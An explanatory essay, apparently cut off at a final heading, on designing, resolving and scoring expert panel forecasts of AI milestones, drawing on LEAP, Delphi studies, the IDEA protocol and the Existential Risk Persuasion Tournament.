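# Eliciting and scoring expert panel forecasts of AI milestones when rounds are few

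## Expert panels on AI milestones and why feedback is scarce

An expert panel on AI milestones is a fixed group of people who forecast, more than once, whether and when AI will reach stated levels of capability. A milestone is something an outsider can check, such as a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by a given date. In spring 2026, for example, members of one panel forecast the year in which an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030, while the median member of the public, answering the same question, said 2037.

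Governments, companies and charities already take advice from AI experts, but much of it is too general for anyone to judge right or wrong later. A panel forecast attaches a number and a date to the claim. The panel in the example above, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods and applies them to subjects such as AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. Its forecasts are intended for policymakers but also serve as a reference point in wider arguments. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which accompanied the launch of a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models, cites the panel's estimates of an AI-related catastrophe (0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050) beside the far higher figure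 of an AI company's chief executive.

### The kinds of panel

The most familiar source of AI forecasts is the occasional mass survey of researchers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run future of AI, surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These surveys are not strictly panels, since most of the respondents change from one to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates across such surveys. But the median can shift because respondents changed their minds or because different people responded, and readers cannot separate the two effects using the medians alone.

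A forecasting tournament keeps the same people together for longer and gives them a reason to argue. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Its organisers wanted to know whether participants with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who are good at short-term forecasts tend to hold particular beliefs about long-term risks.

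The Delphi method is older than either of these and aims at consensus. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Alon and colleagues found 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024, on subjects from health care and manufacturing to general capabilities. Delphi studies have traditionally suffered from long timetables and experts dropping out. A recent variant uses generative AI models to speed up consensus-building.

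People in this field use "round" to mean two things. A *wave* is a single survey of the panel, usually with new questions, separated from the next by weeks or years. In a *revision round*, panelists answer the same question again after seeing one another's answers. A Delphi study could complete three revision rounds in a month without a single outcome becoming known. Its panelists would have learned a lot about their colleagues' views without finding out who is right. Extra waves at least allow time for outcomes to become known, so feedback depends more on the spacing of waves and the dates in the questions than on how many times panelists respond.

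### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. At least one of the first three waves was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had put serious effort into the institute's previous studies.

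The institute deliberately sought prominent experts. It built its invitation lists from top-cited authors, staff at leading AI companies, attendees of economics conferences on AI and researchers at think tanks, then added honorees from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI and people whom other invitees recommended. Of the 4,013 people on the four main lists, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey.

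Those who joined also differed from those who did not. Some 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, against 14% of invitees, while employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to bring these shares closer to those of the invitees, and report that their main results barely change. This is somewhat reassuring, but weights can correct only for measured traits. People who agree to spend most of an hour a month on AI forecasts may well differ in ways that age and employer do not capture from people who delete the invitation.

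The plan is to run a wave of five or six questions roughly every month for at least three years. Questions cover the inputs to AI (investment, electricity), its capabilities, its adoption, its effects on society and broad scenarios for the future. Panelists see background information and past data for each question, and write a short rationale for their answer. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation, plus prizes for accuracy. At that rate, full participation by all 339 experts would cost $678,000 a year before prizes. That is more than a year's share of the Open Philanthropy grant, so adding waves to get more feedback would be expensive.

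LEAP's questions take a few standard forms. A *probability forecast* gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an event will happen. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. For quantities, panelists usually give *quantile forecasts*, which are values that the true figure will fall below with a stated probability. For example, the experts' median forecasts for the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28% at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panelist who gives these values thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be below 9%, a 50% chance that it will be below 18%, and a 25% chance that it will be above 28%.

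*Resolution* means settling a question using a source and rule that the organisers named in advance. If a question names a benchmark's official results page and the end of 2026, the score on that page on that date resolves it, even if the score seems unrepresentative. *Calibration* means that a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven should occur. Checking calibration takes a collection of events, because you can't tell from one event whether a 70% forecast was calibrated.

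Some LEAP questions are asked once, to cover a new model or a policy debate, and others are due to recur about once a year. The first repeat came in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, nine months after the original. Panelists again forecast how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people are being compared, the rise reflects changed opinions rather than a change in who responded, which the occasional surveys struggle to show. But because the question is about 2040, nobody yet knows whether the new forecasts are better than the old ones, and panelists who revised theirs have received no feedback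 on either.

Murphy and colleagues name five difficulties that surveys of this kind face:

- The list of people invited may be too narrow, and those who reply may not resemble those who do not.
- Views on AI change, so a single survey goes stale.
- Vague questions allow forecasters with opposite views to claim that each was right.
- Long-term forecasts take too long to check for anyone who must decide soon.
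- Forecasting is tiring, and most surveys pay the same whatever the answer, so respondents may skimp or use the form to express what they would like to happen.

Wider recruitment, weighting, repeated waves and detailed resolution rules deal with much of this. The last two difficulties are harder because LEAP's remedies for them work only after a fair number of questions have resolved. Murphy and colleagues hope to identify the panelists with the best short-run records and examine their long-run forecasts, and they use accuracy prizes to encourage care and honesty.

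### Counting the outcomes

LEAP planned to ask its panelists 60 to 72 questions a year, in twelve waves of five or six. The actual pace has been somewhat slower. The eighth wave closed about eleven months after the launch, which implies 40 to 48 questions.

Only questions with near dates can resolve soon, and their share varies a lot between waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises Wave 4, from late 2025, and four of the five forecasting questions it describes include a 2026 date. The summary of Wave 8 has one forecast for the end of 2026, alongside questions about 2040 and about whether human-level AI will arrive before 2100. If half of all questions carry a date within about a year, which is a generous assumption, a panelist who completes every wave would see 30 to 36 outcomes a year on the planned schedule,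 or 20 to 24 from the first eight waves. Many panelists miss waves, however. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, though by only 4% between the second and the third.

Forecasts of one quantity at several dates provide less feedback than the same number of unrelated forecasts. LEAP's question on work hours covered 2025, 2027 and 2030, so it will eventually produce three outcomes. But a panelist who expected too much AI use in 2025 probably expected too much in 2027 as well, so the second outcome will mostly repeat what the first showed. A similar problem arises across questions when one strong new model exceeds forecasts on several benchmarks in the same month.

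Other designs give forecasters even less feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 172 questions (22%) had known outcomes by mid-2025, about three years after the tournament ran. That is roughly 13 a year. The AI Impacts surveys have been one to six years apart, and surveys in that tradition have typically used horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. A researcher who answered in both 2016 and 2022 forecast twice in six years, and was paid for taking part, not for accuracy. By comparison, a weather forecaster who states the chance of rain every morning gets 365 outcomes a year, each within a day.

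### What a panelist could learn from them

Whether 30 outcomes a year is a lot depends on what a panelist is trying to learn.

Panelists need the least feedback to learn facts about AI. In Wave 4 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. A panelist, or anyone who had never made a forecast, could learn from that single result that AI was improving at programming faster than they had thought. It is less clear how much faster, because the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. Such results come out all the time, whether or not a wave is under way.

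Calibration is slower to learn because a panelist has to judge it from her own record, which is noisy by chance. Suppose her quantile forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so that in the long run the truth falls between her 25th and 75th percentiles half the time. Out of 30 independent outcomes, she should expect 15 inside that range, but the number will land anywhere from 10 to 20 about 96% of the time. If she sees 12, her ranges may be too narrow, or the shortfall may be chance. She could not determine which from a full year of LEAP, even at the generous rate above, and correlated outcomes would make her record even less informative. But what she does learn about calibration may carry over to questions on quite different subjects, unlike a fact about a particular benchmark.

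When few outcomes are known, panelists can misjudge which reports a payment scheme rewards. Suppose a panelist believes an event is 80% likely but reports 95%, under a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for honest reports. If her belief is sound, such events happen four times out of five on average, and each time the exaggerated report scores better than the honest one would have. When the event doesn't happen, the exaggerated report scores worse, by enough to outweigh the gains from the other four. After only a few outcomes, she may not have had such a loss, and her results would then give her no reason to stop exaggerating.

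## Writing questions that can be settled

If a panel sees perhaps 30 outcomes a year, losing many of them to badly written questions leaves too few for scoring. The question writer has to choose a milestone, a date, a source that will settle the question, and a form for the answer.

### Milestone, source and date

Writing a milestone that outsiders can check is harder than it sounds. The third wave of LEAP included a question about what share of lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues later dropped it from their analysis because forecasters had understood it in opposing ways.

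Familiar labels can mislead too. Many surveys have asked about "HLMI", but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed machine-learning researchers, uses the letters for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence. The human-level version means that machines can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, while the high-level version, which AI Impacts uses, means that they outperform humans at every task. If the last few tasks are the hardest, the two milestones could arrive decades apart.

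Narrow milestones are easier to settle but give policymakers less information. LEAP's first wave asked for the highest score any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. People can look up a score, but a high one would not show that AI can do a mathematician's job. LEAP therefore also asks broad questions, one of which caused the most trouble.

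The best source for settling a question is usually a figure that someone outside the panel already publishes. For FrontierMath, that figure comes from Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the benchmark. Where no data exist, LEAP plans to ask its panelists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value. The question can then be settled, but by the same people whose forecasts are being scored.

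Even a good source may revise its figures. When LEAP asked about work hours assisted by generative AI, it showed panelists a starting value of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who forecast that the share would double could prove right because of the revision alone.

A single deadline can cause problems when an event is reported later than it happens. LEAP asked what percentage of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027, to be settled from company reports and similar data "with a cutoff date of Jan 1, 2028". If the cutoff applies to publication, figures for the last weeks of 2027 will probably come too late. Question writers can avoid this by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the source's report of it.

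### The form of the answer

Suppose the milestone is a score of 90% on FrontierMath. The organisers could ask for the probability that AI will reach it by the end of 2030, the year by which AI has a 50% chance of reaching it, or quantiles of the best score at the end of 2030. Each type of question has its own scoring rule.

A *probability by a fixed year* is often what a decision-maker wants, and it settles as yes or no on a known day. It also suits events with no natural scale, such as the solution of a famous mathematical problem. But a yes or no loses information, since best scores of 30% and 89% would both count as "no" if the threshold were 90%. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked to express them. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage,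 but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

When a question asks for the *year at a fixed probability*, the organisers don't have to pick a year that may later look absurdly early or late. But an answer of 2045 can't be settled until AI reaches the milestone or 2045 passes, and a panelist who thinks AI may never reach it has no obvious answer.

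LEAP's eighth wave allowed for "never" by splitting the question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert's answers were 80% and 2050, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarised as a median forecast of AGI by 2050. But an expert who gave those answers would put the chance by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%. The median expert's 75th percentile was 2065, which gives a 60% chance by that year. That expert's overall chance would therefore reach 50% between 2050 and 2065.

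*Quantiles of a quantity* get the most out of a single outcome because they show how far off a forecast was and in which direction. They are usually the best choice for anything measured on a scale when a panel has few outcomes. But they don't directly give the probability of passing a threshold. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts predict that AI will saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, which means that 23% gave a median forecast of at least 90%. An expert whose median was 85% would not be counted, even if they thought a score above 90% was quite likely. If the threshold matters, panelists should also give the probability of passing it.

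### How wording moves the answers

Forecasts of the same milestone can differ depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%, when consistent answers would have given 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years with the definition held constant.

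The choice of milestone changed the answers much more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor". A year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The gap between the milestones is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

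*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that full automation also requires economic deployment, which would account for a delay. But the survey's definition covered only whether machines *could be built* to do every occupation better and more cheaply, not whether anyone would use them. The 69-year gap is probably due in large part to what people think of when they read "task" and "occupation", which should make readers wary of both dates.

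A panel that repeats its questions can keep the wording fixed, so that the effect of new wording isn't mistaken for a change in the experts' views. If organisers must change the wording, they can give each version to a random half of the panel for one wave and measure the difference in forecasts.

### LEAP's "General AI Progress" question

In its first wave, LEAP described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In "moderate progress", it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. In "rapid progress", no freelance engineer can outperform it, and it does years of research in months or less.

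Panelists forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match when surveyed in December 2030, not how likely they thought each scenario was. The first version of the paper nonetheless reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. A footnote described the forecasts in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose a given scenario.

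Readers objected in the comments under the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. One compared the question to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning the election.

A panelist who is 70% sure that progress will be slow might expect 95% of the panel to choose "slow" if it is, and 10% to choose it if it isn't. Her most likely result is 95%, but her average over both futures is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%. LEAP scores such answers by squared error, which rewards the average, but someone without that in mind could reasonably write 95%. A colleague who is just as sure of slow progress might expect more disagreement among the experts, with 60% choosing "slow" if it comes and 30% if it doesn't, which gives an average of 51%. If she writes 95% and he writes his average, their answers could be 44 points apart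 even though they have the same beliefs about AI.

Working backwards from the published figure is no easier. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if rapid progress came, and 20% if it didn't. If she answers 23%, her own probability of rapid progress is only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%. Her answer equals her probability only under special assumptions. The simplest is that the whole panel will recognise and choose the right scenario.

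Members of the institute defended the design by arguing that a panel's vote can settle the question, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that asking for a forecast of the vote separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what he expects his peers to conclude. Both points are fair, but neither makes the answer a probability. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the paper and the announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

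The correction to the report can't fix answers from panelists who misread the question. One superforecaster said he had misread it, and others may well have too, since the scenarios filled several pages and the organisers themselves had confused the versions.

Another complaint was that panelists could not answer "none of these". The slow scenario includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, so someone who expected less than that still had to forecast votes for "slow". The institute replied that "best matching" covers futures below the slowest scenario, and agreed to add the phrase when presenting the results. It also said that others thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

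One critic proposed splitting the question into three:

- How likely do you think slow, moderate and rapid progress are?
- How likely is each to be the panel's most common choice?
- If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (And likewise for the other two.)

The first question would give readers the opinion they wanted, but nobody could score it. The December 2030 survey could settle the second. The third is harder to settle than it looks, because someone other than the panel would have to decide whether progress had been rapid. Asking the first two would probably be enough. LEAP's later AGI question resembles the second, since it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

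### When the yardstick changes

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. LEAP's question covers Tiers 1 to 3, the three easier levels, at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so two of its three dates fall after the correction.

Murphy and colleagues had planned for changes to the benchmark. If Epoch AI made any change other than adding a harder fourth tier, the institute would pay Epoch AI or another contractor to test leading models on the April 2025 version. If that proved impossible, the institute would settle the question by consulting at least three experts from outside the panel.

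The rule keeps the test fixed, but the developer has since corrected the version it specifies. A model that correctly solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. If more than a tenth of the keys in the old Tiers 1 to 3 were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score below 90%. But switching to the new version would change the question after panelists had answered it. The institute would do best to award prizes under its published rule and also report the score on the corrected version.

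SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, has some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

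One LEAP question depends on both benchmarks. In Wave 3, panelists forecast the average scores of the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) and the best closed models on FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a test of abstract reasoning. The errors may not cancel out in this comparison, because some models may have seen more of the test problems than others.

Sources also fail for mundane reasons. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI models write 1,499 questions due to settle within about three months. An expert forecaster checked 100 of them and found that three had to be voided. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures for the other two. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate of voided questions on Metaculus,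 a public forecasting platform, at about 8%. At that rate, a panel would lose two or three of its 30 outcomes a year, and the risk is greater for questions that stay open for years.

A few rules, written into each question before anyone answers, prevent most disputes:

- Name the version of the source and say whether later corrections count.
- List substitute sources in order, and let people outside the panel choose if none of them fits.
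- Declare a question void only if nobody can establish the outcome or if a stated condition never came about. Whoever decides this should not have seen the forecasts.
- Leave void questions out of everyone's score.

Benchmark questions need a rule for saturation, because developers often stop reporting on a benchmark once models score near the top. If that voided the question, the panel's record would lose the cases in which AI advanced fastest, and the panelists who foresaw those advances would get no credit. LEAP sends such cases to outside experts. A simpler rule would be to count a threshold as passed once any accepted report shows a score above it.

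### Pairing a distant milestone with near dates

If a milestone is ten years away, organisers can add a question about the same quantity that settles within months. LEAP did this for its question about eight-hour software tasks. That question relies on METR, an organisation that tests AI models and publishes an "80% time horizon" for each, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In Wave 8, panelists also forecast the longest such horizon by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened.

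On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that earlier respondents had expected by December had therefore happened by May. Panelists who answered in the last three days could have looked up the result, so organisers should record when each forecast is submitted.

The two sets of answers don't fit together well. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave this a 50% chance only by 2030. The experts may have expected a slowdown, or answered each question without considering the other. The medians may also come from different people. Without knowing which explanation applies, nobody can say how far a surprise in 2026 should move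 the forecast for 2030.

Organisers could ask directly how a near outcome would affect a later forecast, for example, "If the longest horizon at the end of 2026 is above four hours, in what year do you expect eight-hour tasks to have become reliable?" The answer would record how much the panelist intends to learn from the near outcome before she knows it. With a threshold of six hours, the question might come too late to be interesting. LEAP has since made wider use of conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes how panelists in Wave 9 forecast many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. Only forecasts whose scenario comes about can be settled, so organisers who use conditions need more questions to get the same number of settled forecasts.

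A companion question is also of little use unless people who disagree about the distant milestone also disagree about the near one. Suppose one camp expects AGI by 2035, another expects it after 2060, and a reader gives each a 50% chance of being right. If the first camp gives a near event an 80% chance, the second gives it 20%, and the event happens, the reader should raise her probability that the first camp is right to 80%. If the camps had given the event 60% and 50%, she should raise it only to about 55%.

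Questions about benchmark scores one year ahead may well fail to distinguish forecasters who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) soon from those who expect it much later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines one-year forecasts by people who mostly expected HLMI by 2040. Their median forecasts on five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close to the actual scores. But someone who expects HLMI in 2070 could have extended the same trend lines by a year and done just as well.

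### From a vague claim to a question

If someone claims that *AI will soon be able to do a software engineer's job*, people could argue for years about whether the claim had come true.

The question writer first specifies what the AI must do, such as complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The milestone requires success on 80% of such tasks, so that one lucky success doesn't count. METR already publishes a figure for this and can serve as the source. The writer must then decide whether unreleased models count (METR's May update included a preview) and whether the central estimate is enough when METR's range of uncertainty is wide. The writer also replaces "soon" with the end of 2028 and allows three more months for METR to publish. The answer is a probability because policymakers would want to know how likely the milestone is.

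With rules for what could go wrong, the question reads:

> What is the probability that an AI model tested by METR on or before 31 December 2028 has an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours? METR's central estimate, published by 31 March 2029, settles the question. Preview models count. If METR has changed its method, its newest estimate counts. If METR reports only a lower bound for a model's horizon, and that bound is eight hours or more, the answer is yes. If METR has stopped publishing, three experts from outside the panel will decide using the most similar published tests. The question is void if fewer than two of them find the evidence sufficient.

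Panelists could also give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have published by 30 June 2027.

The new question covers less than the original claim. Engineers also work out what their customers need and maintain systems for years, and a model could pass the eight-hour mark without being able to do either.

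## Running the rounds

Organisers must decide whether panelists answer a question alone or see one another's answers first. Discussion may give each panelist better information, but it also makes the answers less independent. A panel's average tends to beat its typical member because panelists make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

If 20 panelists make independent errors of the same typical size, the average of their forecasts has a twentieth of the variance (the expected squared error) of a single forecast. If every pair of panelists' errors has a correlation of 0.3, the average has about a third of the variance of a single forecast, which is no better than averaging three independent panelists. Discussion that raises the correlation therefore has to improve the individual forecasts enough to offset the increase in the average's variance.

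### What panelists see of one another

In a plain survey, panelists don't see one another's answers. The AI Impacts surveys and each wave of LEAP work this way, although LEAP panelists can edit their own forecasts for a short time. Panelists' errors in such surveys will still be correlated, since they read the same news and background notes.

A plain survey can still make some use of panelists' earlier answers. In LEAP's first wave, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. Murphy and colleagues turned the replies into a list and, in Wave 2, asked what percentage of the expert panelists would regard each item as a serious limitation by the end of 2030.

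The Delphi method adds revision rounds. Between rounds, panelists see a summary of the group's answers, usually with the reasons but never with names. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing or the planned rounds run out.

Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or back down in public. But everyone can see the middle of the group's answers, and a panelist who moves towards it only because others are there adds no information. In an early experiment that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first and only about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody could check whether the experts had moved closer to the truth.

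The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed for environmental and biosecurity risks, allows open discussion but doesn't aim at consensus. Panelists first research the question and give a private estimate. For a quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. They then see the group's estimates and discuss the differences, while a facilitator asks for evidence and clears up misunderstandings. Each panelist then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. A persuasive talker can influence the whole group more easily than in a Delphi study, but nobody has to announce a change of mind.

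The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), exposed participants to more of one another's views at each stage. Between June and October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters first forecast alone, the only stage in which their forecasts were independent. They then forecast in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments.

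Any panel that uses revision rounds should keep the first answers as well as the last. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers can compare how accurate the average was before and after revision, with no extra work for the panelists.

### Whether revision improves accuracy

Delphi has done well in controlled comparisons, which Rowe and Wright reviewed in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). It was more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties.

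Many of these experiments asked students about facts found in an almanac. If one member of a group knows the answer, or something close to it, a revision round can spread that knowledge. No member of an AI panel knows when AI will reach a milestone, so members may have less to learn from each other.

A later experiment also found a benefit, though again on factual questions. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, asked 227 people ten questions, with 11 groups using each of the four methods. Delphi was more accurate than the simple average of the members' earlier estimates, but the four methods did not differ significantly overall.

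Seeing other people's numbers without their reasons may do harm. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts several times. When the students saw one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not improve. A Delphi summary that gives only a median and a range could well have the same effect.

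The evidence for IDEA includes forecasts of real events. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018), 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Second estimates were better than first ones, and the groups' averages beat nearly all the individuals. But because every group held discussions, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from discussion rather than from simply thinking about the questions a second time.

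The best evidence on teams comes from a tournament with plenty of feedback. In *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (2014), Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate. Many of the questions settled within months, so team members could learn whose arguments had held up. Members of an AI panel who see 30 outcomes a year, many of them correlated, would find that much harder to learn.

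For a panel that meets rarely, a single revision round with written reasons is probably worthwhile on near-term questions, where some panelists know of results that others have missed. The case for it is weaker on distant milestones, where two attempts to settle disagreements had little success.

### Where discussion failed to close the gap

Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

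People may look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried others would be when they predicted other participants' forecasts. These predictions were part of reciprocal scoring, a way to reward answers that nobody can yet check.

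Another possible explanation is that a large tournament with dozens of questions leaves too little time for any one argument. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It had 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts discuss only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

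The 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 "sceptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Over eight weeks, the two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

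The groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at some point in the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about what will happen this century, and how bad it will be. A survey that asked only about 2100 would not have shown this.

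The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most experts would respond to such a discussion. But its result is consistent with *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. If such people did converge on a date for AGI in a revision round, organisers should check whether they had changed their minds or were just tired of arguing.

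### A recent Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study by MIT's FutureTech research group. In September 2025, 272 experts began rating 24 risks from AI, and they could revise their ratings in two further rounds, in October and November. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number qualified to rate each one ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

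Before revising, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, one another's anonymous comments, and comment summaries, at least some of which were AI-generated. The comments exposed some problems with the questions. After reading two others' comments, one expert noticed that nobody had said whether to count all the harm done by a biased AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. A survey without shared comments would have averaged the two interpretations without anyone noticing. The scale also had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, and experts still interpreted the question about such harm differently after revising.

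Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to rate how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, on a five-point scale. They defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it, although their supplement gives the second figure as 50%. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain part of the difference, because a median of 5 out of 5 requires at least half of the answers to be 5, while a median of 3 can come from answers spread over the whole scale.

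The consensus rule didn't apply to the study's probability estimates. On average, experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% reflects uncertainty about the average expert opinion, not about the risk itself. Individual experts disagreed sharply about this probability.

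None of this shows that the forecasts are accurate, and Saeri and colleagues say that the forecasts summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also report that the figures match those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but even 3% and 20% would match by that standard, and the comparison is only with other forecasts. The forecasts can first be checked against outcomes in 2030, and even then it will be hard to settle whether some of the outcomes that count as catastrophic, such as "authoritarian lock-in", have occurred.

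### Dropout and low effort

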